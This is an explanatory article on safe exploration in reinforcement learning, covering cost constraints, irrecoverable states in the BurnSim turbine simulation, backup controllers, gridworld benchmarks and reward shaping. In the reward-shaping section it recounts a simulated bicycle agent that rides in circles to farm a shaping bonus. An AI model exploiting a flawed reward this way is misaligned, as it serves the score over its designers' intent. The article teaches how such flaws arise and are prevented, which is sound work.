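# Benchmark environments for safe exploration in reinforcement learning, and what they show about real industrial systems

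## What is safe exploration, and why is it tested in simulation?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns to control something by trying actions and favouring those that earn a high score. Some of these actions turn out badly, and in a power station or a chemical plant a bad action can break a machine or injure someone. Safe exploration means learning by trial while avoiding harmful states, both during learning and afterwards. In *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (2008), Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues posed the problem for industrial plants and tested their proposed solution on a much simplified simulation of a gas turbine. Most work on the subject still takes place in simulation.

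### An agent that sets fuel flow

Suppose an agent controls the fuel supply of a gas turbine. At each time step it receives the state, which is the current fuel flow and the strength of the "humming", a disturbance in the combustion chamber that appears at high output and can damage the machine. The agent then chooses an action, which is to reduce, maintain or increase the fuel flow. The turbine moves to a new state and the agent receives a reward, a number that is higher for more power and lower for more humming. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state. An episode is one run from start to end, often 1,000 time steps, and the return is the sum of its rewards. The agent learns by changing its policy over many episodes to increase the return.

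This set-up is formally called a Markov decision process. "Markov" means that the probability of each next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the turbine reached that state.

An agent that always repeated its best action so far would never find a better one, so it has to explore. The simplest method is ε-greedy exploration, in which the agent takes a random action with a small probability ε and otherwise takes the action it currently rates highest. If ε is 0.1, the agent takes about 100 random actions in an episode of 1,000 steps, and about 100,000 in a thousand episodes. Any of them might add fuel when the humming is already strong. Hans and colleagues point out that every method with such a random component carries some chance of a damaging step. Seeking a higher return also tends to move the agent toward danger, because a turbine's reward is highest at high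 output, where the humming starts.

Much of the theory assumes that an agent can eventually reach any state from any other, and so can recover from any mistake. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) note in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* that this assumption fails in many practical applications, because the agent cannot recover on its own after a catastrophic action.

### Why simulation

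Wrecking a turbine in a simulator does no real damage, and the next episode starts with a new one. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), which introduced the Safety Gym test suite, credit simulators with most of the successes of reinforcement learning up to then. They expected that some training would have to move to real systems, because a good enough simulator may not exist for systems that are very complex or that deal with people. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still treats safety during training as a central challenge, because an agent unsure how a system will respond is exploring with every action it takes.

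Researchers test safe exploration in simulators for practical reasons, even though unsafe actions there do no real harm. A comparison of methods has to include some that act unsafely. Ray and colleagues ran algorithms that had no information about danger alongside ones built to avoid it, to check that their tasks were not safe by default. No operator would let the uninformed algorithms run on a working turbine. A simulator also lets researchers repeat a training run with many seeds (a seed is the number that fixes a run's random choices) and count every unsafe step.

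### Danger as a limit

To count unsafe steps, someone has to define them. The usual framework is the constrained Markov decision process, which adds to the reward a second number per time step, the cost. For the turbine the cost $c_t$ might be 1 whenever the humming exceeds a set level and 0 otherwise. The agent then has to solve

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} r_t\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} c_t\right] \le d .$$

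Here $\pi$ is the policy, $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $T$ is the last step of the episode. The symbol $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ is the average over all the episodes the policy might produce. The cost limit $d$, which a person has to choose, is the highest expected total cost that still counts as safe. A plant with several dangers can have several costs, each with its own limit. Some versions discount later steps, so that they weigh less in both sums. Wachi and colleagues attribute the popularity of this form to its convenience, because expected cost has the same mathematical structure as expected return and many of the methods for one therefore work for the other.

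The constraint's weakness is that it limits only the average cost. Suppose $d = 10$ and the turbine can run under either of two policies. Policy A lets the humming exceed its level for 10 steps in every episode. Policy B keeps it in bounds in 99 episodes out of 100, but lets it exceed the level for all 1,000 steps of the remaining one. Both have an expected cost of 10 and satisfy the constraint, though an operator would hardly consider them equal. Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues (2025) raise this objection for industrial plants in *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering*. They note that the formula does not forbid any individual violation, and they consider a limit on averages insufficient for most engineering systems.

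Whether each of the two policies is acceptable depends on the form of the constraint. In the table, $C$ is the total cost of one episode, and the numerical limits are illustrative.

| Form of constraint | Example | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on expected total cost | average of $C$ at most 10 | meets it | meets it |
| Limit on the probability of exceeding a cost (chance constraint) | $P(C > 50) \le 0.02$ | meets it | meets it |
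| Limit on the average of the worst cases (conditional value at risk, CVaR) | average of $C$ over the worst 1% of episodes at most 50 | meets it, at 10 | breaks it, at 1,000 |
| Limit at every step (hard constraint) | $c_t = 0$ for all $t$ | breaks it | breaks it |

Policy B satisfies the chance constraint because the constraint limits only how often bad episodes occur, not how severe they are. CVaR accounts for severity, and *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) recommends it where rare but severe outcomes are a concern. Some papers write the level for the worst 5% of outcomes as 0.05 and others as 0.95, so it helps to check which convention a paper uses.

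Some of these forms imply others. Every episode with a violation contains at least one unsafe step, so the probability of a violation can't exceed the expected number of unsafe steps. An engineer who wants at most a 1% chance of any violation in an episode can therefore set $d = 0.01$ and use an ordinary method for expected cost. Wachi and colleagues call this kind of substitution a conservative approximation. It can rule out policies that meet the original requirement. Policy B, for example, has exactly a 1% chance of a violation, but its expected cost is a thousand times the substitute limit.

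*Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) ranks the forms of constraint by strength. The strongest hold with certainty at every step, the next hold with a stated probability, and the weakest are ones a method only encourages. The weakest level includes penalties and the standard form in reinforcement learning, a limit on expected total cost. The paper adds that real systems often mix levels, since a limit on what a motor can deliver is usually hard, while a limit on where the robot may go can be soft.

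### Safe while learning, or safe afterwards

People often confuse whether an agent is safe while it learns with whether its finished policy is safe. An agent might wreck fifty simulated turbines in its first hundred episodes and still learn a faultless policy. Conversely, if a backup controller takes over whenever the humming nears its limit, training may pass without incident but produce a policy that is dangerous without the backup.

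The formula above applies to a policy and doesn't cover the training episodes that produce it. Ray and colleagues, who argue for the framework, concede that by itself it offers no way to achieve or evaluate exploration that respects the constraints. Safety in training and safety in use also call for different methods. For training, the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists filters on the agent's actions and recovery policies. For use, it lists evaluation on recorded data, formal monitors, and shields, which block unsafe actions. Brunke and colleagues want robots to be safe in training to avoid costly hardware failures, and safe in use because systems that work near people need certification.

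For plants, Bloor and colleagues also distinguish statistical safety (constraints hold on average) from hard safety (constraints hold at every step). They write that their applications typically need hard safety in both phases. Standard constrained reinforcement learning mainly offers statistical safety for the finished policy, so it generally guarantees neither hard safety nor safety during training.

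That is a judgement by specialists about their field, not a count of plants, and their own mathematics is slightly less strict. Their general control problem requires the plant's state to stay within bounds at each step with probability at least $1-\delta$, and several of the plant methods they review also aim at chance constraints. Some allowance for violations is hard to avoid, because no controller can guarantee safety if a disturbance can be arbitrarily large. But even a small risk at each step accumulates. If $\delta = 0.001$ and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one violation in 1,000 steps can be as high as $1 - 0.999^{1000}$, or about 63%. A limit meant to protect a turbine throughout a run therefore has to bound the chance of any violation during that run.

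### The layers of an industrial control system

In a real plant, the agent would join a control system that already has several layers, which NIST, the US standards institute, describes in its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023). Sensors measure quantities such as temperature or flow and send the readings to local controllers. Each controller compares its reading with a target, called the set point, and adjusts a valve, switch or motor to reduce the difference. Supervisory control oversees many local controllers and sends them their set points. The safety instrumented system, a combination of sensors, logic and valves or switches, has the sole job of bringing the plant to a safe state when a reading crosses a fixed threshold. It is often independent of the ordinary controls, so that a fault in them does not disable it. *Control systems*, guidance from Britain's workplace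 safety regulator, HSE, distinguishes trips, which act once the plant has left its safe limits, from interlocks, which block a dangerous command before it takes effect.

A learning agent can act at more than one level of a control system. Bloor and colleagues describe agents that tune or support the local controllers, and others that choose the set points above them. An agent exploring at the lowest level moves the valve directly, while a bad set point from an agent at the top affects the valve only through a local controller, which responds at its own speed.

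A safety system that shuts the plant down in time may not remove the need for safe exploration. According to HSE, faults in ordinary controls can raise the number of demands on the safety system, and with it the overall probability that the system fails when it has to act. Suppose a trip, or automatic shutdown, fails once in 100 demands. With one demand every ten years, it would fail on average once in a thousand years. If an agent set off the trip every week, it would fail about once every two years, and the shutdowns themselves would also cost money.

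### What a benchmark is for

Voelcker, Hussing and Eaton (2024), in *Can we hop in general?*, define a benchmark as software or data with standard rules for its use and a score for ranking algorithms. They contrast it with an engineer's simulator of one machine. The engineer checks the simulator against the real machine, uses it to develop a controller, and installs that controller. Someone who uses a simulated turbine as a benchmark doesn't need the trained policy, and hopes instead that a learning method that does well on the turbine will do well on similar problems.

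That hope needs evidence beyond the benchmark score. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) argue in *The Benchmarking Epistemology* that a benchmark result by itself supports claims only about that benchmark, and that any wider claim needs further assumptions, each backed by its own evidence. They write about prediction from fixed datasets, but the point applies at least as strongly to control, where the agent's actions determine what data it sees. A benchmark may fail in three ways.

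A safety benchmark may lack construct validity, meaning that it may not measure what it claims to measure. If it adds a cost of 1 for each step above a vibration limit, it treats slightly excessive vibration the same as vibration that tears the machine apart, so a low total cost need not mean little damage. Repeating the test does not solve this problem. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety testing for language models, makes the general point that a benchmark can give the same score every time and still leave out much of what it is supposed to cover.

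A benchmark may not compare methods fairly. Jordan, White and colleagues (2024) argue in *Position* that comparisons in reinforcement learning still produce misleading claims, partly because rigorous ones often take a prohibitive amount of computing time. The choice of test can also change which method does best. Voelcker and colleagues trained the same algorithms, with 30 seeds, on two widely used versions of a task in which a simulated one-legged robot has to hop forward. On one version, two methods that learn a model of the robot did at least as well as a popular method without such a model. On the other, the same two methods earned no reward, while the popular method struggled but learned something. The second version has an extra joint and a different reward, and its episodes do not stop when the robot falls. Removing that stop from the first version reproduced the failure for only one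 of the two methods.

Finally, a benchmark may lack predictive validity, meaning that its results don't predict results on the real system. Evidence from image recognition is somewhat reassuring. Freiesleben and Zezulka report that when researchers rebuilt the test set of ImageNet, the best-known image recognition benchmark, models scored about 11% to 14% worse on the new images, but their ranking stayed the same. They conclude that rankings support wider claims than absolute scores do. A stable ranking may be enough for choosing a research direction, but a turbine operator needs an absolute number, because the combustion chamber can tolerate only a fixed amount of humming, and a method that produces less humming than its rivals can still exceed that limit.

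## How does a small plant model test safe exploration?

The turbine in the examples so far comes from BurnSim, a simulation that Hans and colleagues wrote at Siemens to try out their method. Three formulas define the simulation completely, so anyone can calculate which of its states are dangerous and check a method against those calculations, which nobody can do for a real turbine.

### The equations

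The fuel flow $f$ runs from 0 to just under 1 and also stands for power output. The humming $h$ can be any number from 0 upward. Each of the three actions changes the fuel by 0.05 or keeps it:

$$f_{t+1} = \begin{cases} f_t - 0.05 & \text{for "decrease", if } f_t - 0.05 \ge 0 \\ f_t + 0.05 & \text{for "increase", if } f_t + 0.05 < 1 \\ f_t & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The new fuel level then sets the new humming:

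$$h_{t+1} = \max\left(2 f_{t+1} h_t,\ \frac{f_{t+1}}{5}\right)$$

At a fuel level of 0.50, the factor $2f$ equals 1 and the humming stays constant. At 0.90 the humming grows by 80% per step, and at 0.40 it shrinks by 20%. The second term sets a minimum, so a turbine with any fuel always hums a little.

Only humming above this floor lowers the reward:

$$r_t = 4 f_{t+1}^2 - \left(\frac{h_{t+1} - f_{t+1}/5}{5}\right)^2$$

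A transition is a step from one state to the next, and Hans and colleagues count it as fatal if its reward is below −1. The agent has to gather enough data to find a good policy without making a fatal transition.

### States that look safe but are already lost

A fatal transition may come several steps after the mistake that caused it. Hans and colleagues therefore sort states by what can still happen from them:

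- A *supercritical* state is one from which no policy can guarantee that a fatal transition never occurs.
- A *critical* state still allows recovery, but at least one of its actions is fatal or leads to a supercritical state.
- A *safe* state has no such action, so one arbitrary step from it can't ruin the turbine.

Take two turbines at fuel 0.90, one with humming of 1.0 and the other with humming of 0.5. Both cut fuel at every step.

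| Step | Fuel | Humming, from 1.0 | Reward | Humming, from 0.5 | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 3.21 | 0.50 | 3.24 |
| 1 | 0.85 | 1.70 | 2.80 | 0.85 | 2.87 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 2.72 | 2.30 | 1.36 | 2.50 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 4.08 | 1.63 | 2.04 | 2.11 |
| 4 | 0.70 | 5.71 | 0.72 | 2.86 | 1.66 |
| 5 | 0.65 | 7.43 | −0.44 | 3.71 | 1.18 |
| 6 | 0.60 | 8.91 | −1.65 | 4.46 | 0.69 |
| 7 | 0.55 | 9.80 | −2.55 | 4.90 | 0.29 |
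| 8 | 0.50 | 9.80 | −2.76 | 4.90 | 0.08 |

The starting rewards differ by only 0.03, but the turbine with humming of 1.0 makes a fatal transition at the sixth step. The other turbine never earns a reward below 0, no matter how long the cuts continue.

No other policy would have saved the turbine that started at 1.0, so its starting state is supercritical. To reach 0.60, the fuel has to pass through every level in between, and any extra step on the way multiplies the humming again. The humming is therefore at least 8.91 on arrival, and the reward at most −1.65. If the fuel never reaches 0.60, the humming grows by at least 30% per step until the reward drops below −1 anyway. The state with humming of 0.5 is critical because cutting the fuel works, but holding the fuel at 0.90 for a single step raises the humming to 0.90, and from there no policy can save the turbine.

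Both starting points are hypothetical, because a turbine that starts without fuel builds up humming of at least 1.76 by the time its fuel reaches 0.90. The same contrast appears among states it can reach. At fuel 0.85, humming of 1.0 and 1.5 give rewards of 2.86 and 2.82. If the agent then cuts the fuel at every step, the reward never falls below −0.28 when humming starts at 1.0, but it reaches −1.71 at the sixth step when humming starts at 1.5. *Method for the computer-assisted exploration of states of a technical system* (Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues, 2013), the patent on their method, describes a more drastic case. An agent that raises the fuel at every step arrives at 0.95 with humming of 3.35, where the formula still gives a reward of about 3.2. Even if the agent cuts the fuel at once, the humming climbs to 59.14 and the reward falls to −138.45.

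Later papers call such states irrecoverable. The example in *Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter* (2024) is a car that is still on the road but moving too fast, too close to the edge. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) also assumes that an irrecoverable state leads to a violation within some fixed number of steps, so a planner with a perfect model can avoid the state by looking that many steps ahead. A planner that looks less far ahead can miss the violation. In the table, a planner that looked five steps ahead would find nothing worse than −0.44 and would accept the lost state.

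### How the method avoids them

The agent does not know the BurnSim equations, so it has to judge an untried action from earlier experience. Hans and colleagues give it two tools for this, an estimate of the lowest reward an action will lead to and a backup controller that returns the turbine to a safe state.

Whenever an exploratory action leads to an unknown state, the backup controller takes over and steers the system back to familiar states. The agent records the starting state, the action and the lowest reward on the way back. It uses these records to estimate the lowest reward for a new action, and doesn't take the action if the estimate is below −1. In BurnSim, the agent makes this estimate by fitting a quadratic curve to the nearest records, ten by default.

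This procedure judges an action by whether one particular backup controller could recover from it. A poor backup controller therefore makes some actions look dangerous that a better one could recover from. The prediction is also an extrapolation, because the records cover only actions that the turbine survived, and the agent needs predictions for actions that go a little further. Hans and colleagues list the error of this estimate among their open questions.

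*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) uses the same idea. It counts a state as recoverable if a simulated backup policy has a high probability of returning the system to a known safe set within a fixed number of steps. A lower step limit saves computing time but can make the method more cautious.

Many plants already have a controller that can serve as the backup. BurnSim's ready-made backup controller raises the fuel if it is at 0.40 or below and lowers it otherwise. The fuel eventually alternates between 0.40 and 0.45. At these levels, the humming falls by 28% every two steps until it reaches its minimum.

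Where no such controller exists, the agent has to learn one. Ordinary reinforcement learning is unsuitable for this, because a policy that maximises the sum of rewards may accept one disastrous step for the sake of many good ones. Its central formula, the Bellman optimality equation, defines the value $Q^*$ of taking action $a$ in state $s$ as the expected reward plus the value of the best action afterwards:

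$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[R^a_{s,s'} + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\right]$$

Here $s'$ is the next state, $R^a_{s,s'}$ is the reward for getting there, and $\gamma$ is a discount just below 1 that keeps the sum finite. Hans and colleagues replace the sum by a minimum:

$$Q^*_{\min}(s,a) = \min_{s'} \min\left[R^a_{s,s'},\ \max_{a'} Q^*_{\min}(s',a')\right]$$

The value of an action is now the lowest reward still to come if the agent acts as well as possible from then on. If chance affects the next state, the outer minimum takes the worst possibility. For the two turbines in the table, the value of cutting fuel at the start is about −2.8 with humming of 1.0 and about 0.08 with humming of 0.5. The threshold of −1 lies between these values, so they separate two states whose present rewards are almost the same.

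Hans and colleagues point out that a value of minus infinity everywhere also satisfies the altered equation. They avoid this useless solution by starting the calculation from plus infinity, so that the real rewards replace the starting values in the first round.

Current work on safety filters, which override a controller's dangerous actions, uses an equation of the same form. In *CrossSafe* (2026) it reads

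$$V(s) = \min\left\{m(s),\ \max_{a} V(f(s,a))\right\},$$

where $f(s,a)$ is the next state and $m(s)$, written $h(s)$ in the original, is a safety margin that is negative in failure states. The margin takes the place of the reward. *$\lambda$-Reachability* (2026) explains why such an equation is hard to learn from directly: repeated updates do not necessarily draw different initial guesses together, as they do with the ordinary Bellman equation. The usual remedy, which the paper credits to Fisac and colleagues, mixes a small share of the present margin into every update. This gives the equation a single solution, which approaches the original one as that share shrinks to zero.

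With the estimate and the backup controller in place, the agent explores level by level:

1. It first lets the backup controller run until the turbine settles. All states on the way get level 0.
2. In each level-0 state it tries every action that the estimate allows. A new state that it discovers this way gets level 1.
3. After each discovery the backup controller takes the turbine back. Any new state on the return journey keeps the level of the state before it.
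4. When no permitted action remains at level 0, the agent moves on to level 1, and so on upward until it has tried everything it considers safe.

To reach a state with untried actions, the agent also needs a route. It can build a map of all known states and search it for a path, but this works only if the same action always has the same result and the number of states is small. Otherwise, it can group similar states into clusters and use reinforcement learning to find a route, with a reward of 1 for arriving.

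### The two experiments

Hans and colleagues ran the method once with the ready-made backup controller and once with a controller learned from a teacher's demonstration of 324 transitions. Both runs finished without a fatal transition, and they then used the collected data to train policies in two ways. The step counts come from the patent.

| | Ready-made backup | Backup learned from a teacher |
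|---|---|---|
| Route finding | search on a map | reinforcement learning on clusters |
| Exploration steps | about 52,000 | about 98,000 |
| Average reward, dynamic programming | 1.164 | 1.132 |
| Average reward, Neural Fitted Q-Iteration | 1.166 | 1.166 |
| Average reward, optimal policy | 1.166 | 1.166 |

Dynamic programming here calculates values for the visited states and uses the nearest known value for the rest. Neural Fitted Q-Iteration trains a neural network on the recorded transitions, and it matched the optimum on both datasets.

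The differences between the rewards are larger than they look, because a policy can earn 1.0 per step just by holding the fuel at 0.50, with the humming at its minimum. No policy can hold the fuel higher for long, because the humming would grow, so the optimal policy has to earn its extra 0.166 by moving the fuel up and down. The policy that earns 1.132 gets about four fifths of that extra reward.

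The teacher's run often contained only one action for a given state, and it was not always the best one. The learned controller copied that action in the state and its neighbours, so it reduced the humming more slowly than the ready-made controller. Rewards on the way back were lower, and the estimate ruled out actions sooner. Hans and colleagues say this is why the explored area was smaller. They attribute the larger number of steps to the same weakness and to less reliable route finding on clusters.

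That explanation is plausible, but the experiments can't isolate it, because the backup controller and the route finding changed together. The simulations also differed slightly, because for the search on a map the researchers rounded the humming to the nearest 0.02 after every step to keep the number of states small. They acknowledge that this is impossible on a real system. They also didn't compare their method with any other, so the results show that BurnSim can be explored safely, but not how much better this method is than a simpler one.

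### Reading the plot of explored area

Average reward does not measure how close the agent came to disaster or how much safe territory it left unexplored. To show both, Hans and colleagues plot fuel on the horizontal axis and humming on the vertical axis, and draw four curves. One marks the true safety limit, above which the turbine can no longer avoid a fatal transition. Two more show how far each experiment explored. A dotted curve shows the lowest humming that the turbine can reach at each fuel level.

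The equations give the true limit and the dotted curve directly. Some calculated points are:

| Fuel | Highest humming that allows recovery | Lowest reachable humming |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 7.2 | 0.10 |
| 0.80 | 2.0 | 0.58 |
| 0.85 | 1.2 | 0.98 |
| 0.90 | 0.7 | 1.76 |

A perfectly informed agent could explore safely only between these two values. The range narrows as the fuel level rises and disappears at 0.90, so 0.85 is the highest fuel level from which a turbine that started without fuel can still recover.

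A method was too cautious wherever its curve lies well below the true limit, and if the curve rises above the limit, the agent entered lost states, even if the run ended before anything broke. The curve stayed below the limit in both experiments and was lower with the learned backup controller. The area explored with that controller was smaller, but it was still enough for Neural Fitted Q-Iteration to find the optimal policy because it contained every region that policy passes through.

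The plot can include the true limit only because someone wrote the equations. On a real turbine, engineers could draw the explored area but not the limit above it. They could not tell whether the agent had stopped far too early or just short of the limit, and finding out by experiment would mean crossing it.

In *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016) define the explorable area for a wider class of problems. A state is in this area if the agent can infer from known states that the state is safe, and can reach it and return from it by safe routes. Turchetta et al. apply this rule repeatedly until the area stops growing, because each newly explored state may bring others within reach.

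Turchetta and colleagues tested their algorithm on a map of real terrain on Mars, 120 by 70 metres, with a simulated rover that had to avoid climbing steep slopes. One corner held a crater that the rover could enter but not leave. Within 525 measurements, the rover explored over 80% of the safely reachable area and stayed out of the crater. With a version of the algorithm that checked slopes but not whether the rover could return, it soon reached a state with no safe path onward. With random exploration, it eventually attempted a slope that was too steep. Calculating the 80% figure again required an answer key, here a height map that was not available to the rover. The researchers also prove that their algorithm is safe with high probability, but they used a less cautious setting in the experiment than the proof requires.

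### What BurnSim leaves out

A real turbine has far more than two variables, and BurnSim leaves out weather, emissions and delayed readings. *Ensembles for Continuous Actions in Reinforcement Learning* (Duell and Udluft, 2013) uses a fuller simulation from Siemens that predates the company's Industrial Benchmark. The agent adjusts two settings, called pilot and boost. Pilot trades humming against emissions, while boost reduces humming but heats the hardware, and the penalty for too much heat arrives late. The emissions reading blends several past steps, so the agent never sees the current value. For real turbines, Siemens Energy sells *GT Auto Tuner*, a controller that uses reinforcement learning to adjust the fuel distribution and outlet temperature as outside conditions change.

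It has no randomness either, so a route home that worked once will work again. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, criticise the method of Hans and colleagues for relying on the best estimate of how the system behaves and ignoring how uncertain that estimate is. They show that a policy can be safe according to the average of several possible models and still be unsafe. Suppose a relief valve either always opens on command or never does, and both are equally likely. An agent that plans with the average assumes the valve opens half the time, so it expects the valve to open after a few attempts, but there is a 50% chance that it will never open.

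The least realistic simplification may be that the agent can recognise a fatal transition from its reward alone, without a separate sensor for damage. García and Fernández (2014), in *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning*, note that this ties risk to reward. Their own method treats any state too far from familiar ones as risky, whatever its reward.

Tying fatality to reward also lets extra power offset dangerous humming in BurnSim. A humming level of 8 is fatal at fuel 0.50, where the reward is about −1.5, but not at 0.85, where the extra power raises the reward to 0.4. In a real turbine, producing more electricity would hardly reduce the damage that humming does to the combustion chamber. A separate limit on humming would avoid this problem.

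### A grid with a separate danger signal

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) separates danger from reward more fully. It presents a suite of small worlds from the AI company DeepMind, each made of square cells and built to test one safety problem. In the world for safe exploration, a robot on an island has to walk to a goal without stepping into the water, which would break it and end the episode. The robot loses 1 point per step and gains 50 at the goal. At every step it also receives its distance to the nearest water cell, which must stay above zero throughout training.

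On the island, the agent gets a warning before an accident, which the reward in BurnSim does not reliably provide. The island is also easier because the robot moves one cell at a time and has no momentum, so from dry land it can always step back the way it came. In BurnSim, a turbine can reach a state where it can no longer be saved while its reward is still 3.2, and the island has no equivalent state.

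Leike and colleagues trained two standard algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps each. Both learned to reach the goal, but only after stepping into the water more than 100 times. Neither had any mechanism for using the distance signal, so the result shows that ordinary exploration is unsafe on the island, but not how well a method designed for safety would do. The researchers ran 20 seeds and dropped the worst quarter of the runs to reduce variation, which could hide the runs that a safety test is meant to find.

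They describe these worlds as minimal checks, since an algorithm that fails in them is unlikely to be safe in a more complicated setting, but passing proves little. Researchers still use the suite in this way. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) reports tests on five of the suite's worlds with agents that receive a written description of the grid and its rules. The description omits the dangers, so the agents have to learn them from experience.

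## Should danger be a penalty in the reward or a separate constraint?

In BurnSim, danger lowers the reward, so extra power can make up for extra humming. In the island grid, the distance to the water is a separate signal with its own limit. Anyone who builds a test environment or trains an agent for a plant has to choose between these designs, and the choice can change which policy counts as best.

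### Bonuses that guide and penalties that deter

Designers add terms to a reward either to speed up learning or to penalize danger. An agent that earns points only at its goal may wander for a long time before it earns any, so the designer adds a bonus for moving towards the goal, which is called reward shaping. This bonus should leave the best policy unchanged, whereas a danger penalty is meant to change the best policy whenever that policy is unsafe.

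Bonuses can accidentally change which policy is best. Klassen's lecture slides on shaping, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), quote Randløv and Alstrøm, who trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle. They rewarded it for driving towards the goal but did not punish it for driving away, so it drove in circles of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. In Klassen's simplified version, the agent loses 1 point for every move, earns 100 for reaching the goal, and earns a bonus of 3 for each move towards it. A step forward gains 2 points and a step back loses 1, so an agent that keeps repeating the two will eventually collect more than the 100 points at the goal. If a step back also takes away the 3 bonus points, the round trip loses 2 points, as it would without any bonus.

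Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this remedy into a general theorem. The designer gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, which might be higher the closer the state is to the goal. The bonus for moving from $s$ to $s'$ is then

$$F(s,a,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount. Adding such a bonus to the reward never changes which policies are best, because the bonuses along a run cancel almost completely:

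$$\sum_{k=0}^{T-1} \gamma^k \big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{k+1}) - \Phi(s_k)\big) = \gamma^T \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

If a run never ends, the first term on the right shrinks to zero as long as the potentials are bounded. The remaining term, $-\Phi(s_0)$, depends only on the starting state, so every policy gains or loses the same amount. For episodes that end, *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) adds the condition that the leftover term must not depend on the agent's actions. Designers usually ensure this by giving every end state a potential of 0.

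The converse of the theorem also holds. Any other added term that depends on transitions, unless it only rescales the whole reward, can make a worse policy the best one in some task. The exception is when the designer knows enough about the task to rule this out.

Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that an agent with a potential-based bonus makes the same updates as an agent without the bonus whose initial value estimates include the potential. In their 1999 paper, Ng and colleagues tested such bonuses on tasks including a grid where a move succeeded 80% of the time and otherwise went in a random direction. They divided the distance to the goal by 0.8 to roughly estimate the number of steps remaining, and used the negative of that estimate as the potential. They report that potentials of this kind can shorten learning substantially.

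The same cancellation makes this form useless for marking danger. Suppose a designer gives a turbine's state a potential of −10 when its humming exceeds a safe level and 0 otherwise. The agent loses 10 points on entering the danger zone and gets them back on leaving. The discount factors in the formula make the loss and gain cancel exactly, so the agent can cross the zone any number of times at no net loss. If the turbine breaks in the zone and the episode ends there, the end state has a potential of 0, so the agent still gets the 10 points back.

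A danger penalty that works therefore isn't given back when the agent leaves the dangerous state, so it isn't potential-based and can change the best policy. The theorem doesn't determine how large the penalty should be.

### Three routes

Suppose a robot can take a fast route through a hazardous area, take a slower route that mostly avoids it, or stand still. The cost is the number of time steps the robot spends in danger. The fast route earns a reward of 10 at a cost of 40, the slow route earns 6 at a cost of 20, and standing still has a reward and cost of 0. If the designer subtracts $w$ times the cost from the reward, the three options score as follows.

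| | Score | $w = 0.1$ | $w = 0.25$ | $w = 0.4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast route | $10 - 40w$ | **6** | 0 | −6 |
| Slow route | $6 - 20w$ | 4 | **1** | −2 |
| Standing still | $0$ | 0 | 0 | **0** |

The fast route earns the highest reward for any penalty weight below 0.2, and standing still does for any weight above 0.3. Only a weight in between produces the slow route.

This range depends on the rewards as well as the danger. If the price of the delivered goods doubles, so that the routes earn 20 and 12, the range moves to between 0.4 and 0.6. An agent retrained with the old weight of 0.25 would then take the fast route, although the hazard has not changed. The range can also disappear. If the slow route earned 4 instead of 6, it would beat the fast route only for weights above 0.3 and beat standing still only for weights below 0.2, so no weight would make the agent choose the slow route.

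A cost limit expresses the aim directly. Of the two routes, a limit of 25 allows only the slow one, and doubling the rewards doesn't change that. But the usual limit applies only to the average over episodes, so the agent may also mix the routes. If it takes the fast route with probability $p$ and the slow route otherwise, its expected cost is $20 + 20p$, which reaches 25 at $p = 1/4$. The best policy under the limit therefore takes the fast route in a quarter of episodes on average, for an expected return of $6 + 4 \times 1/4 = 7$, and each of those episodes has a cost of 40, well above the limit.

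To avoid such policies, *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (Moghimi and Ávila Pires, 2026) limits the expected excess, which counts only the cost above the budget. In the example, the mixed policy exceeds the budget by 15 in a quarter of its episodes, so its expected excess is 3.75. If the designer allows no excess, the best choice is the slow route, with its return of 6.

Moghimi and Ávila Pires compared a limit on average cost with a limit on the expected excess over the budget, using a simulated car that has to reach a series of goals. With the average limit, the car's mean cost was just below the budget, but its cost in single episodes often exceeded it, sometimes by more than double. Limiting the excess brought the expected excess close to zero, for a relatively small loss of return. An average limit is therefore easy to tighten into a limit closer to what an operator wants, if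 the cost is available as a separate number for each episode.

### The Lagrangian method

An agent needs some way to turn a cost limit into a signal it can learn from. The Lagrangian method does this with a penalty whose weight changes during training. Let $J_r(\pi)$ be the expected return of a policy $\pi$, $J_c(\pi)$ its expected total cost, and $d$ the limit. The method looks for a solution to

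$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\lambda \ge 0}\ \Big[\, J_r(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi) - d\big) \Big].$$

The weight $\lambda$ is called the Lagrange multiplier. The problem is the same as before if an opponent picks $\lambda$ to make the result as low as possible. If a policy exceeds the limit, as the fast route does, the opponent can push the result towards minus infinity by making $\lambda$ ever larger. If the policy stays below the limit, any positive $\lambda$ would raise the result, so the opponent chooses 0 and the result is the policy's plain return. The best policy against this opponent is therefore the one with the highest return among those that meet the limit. In the example, this is the mixture, with a result of 7.

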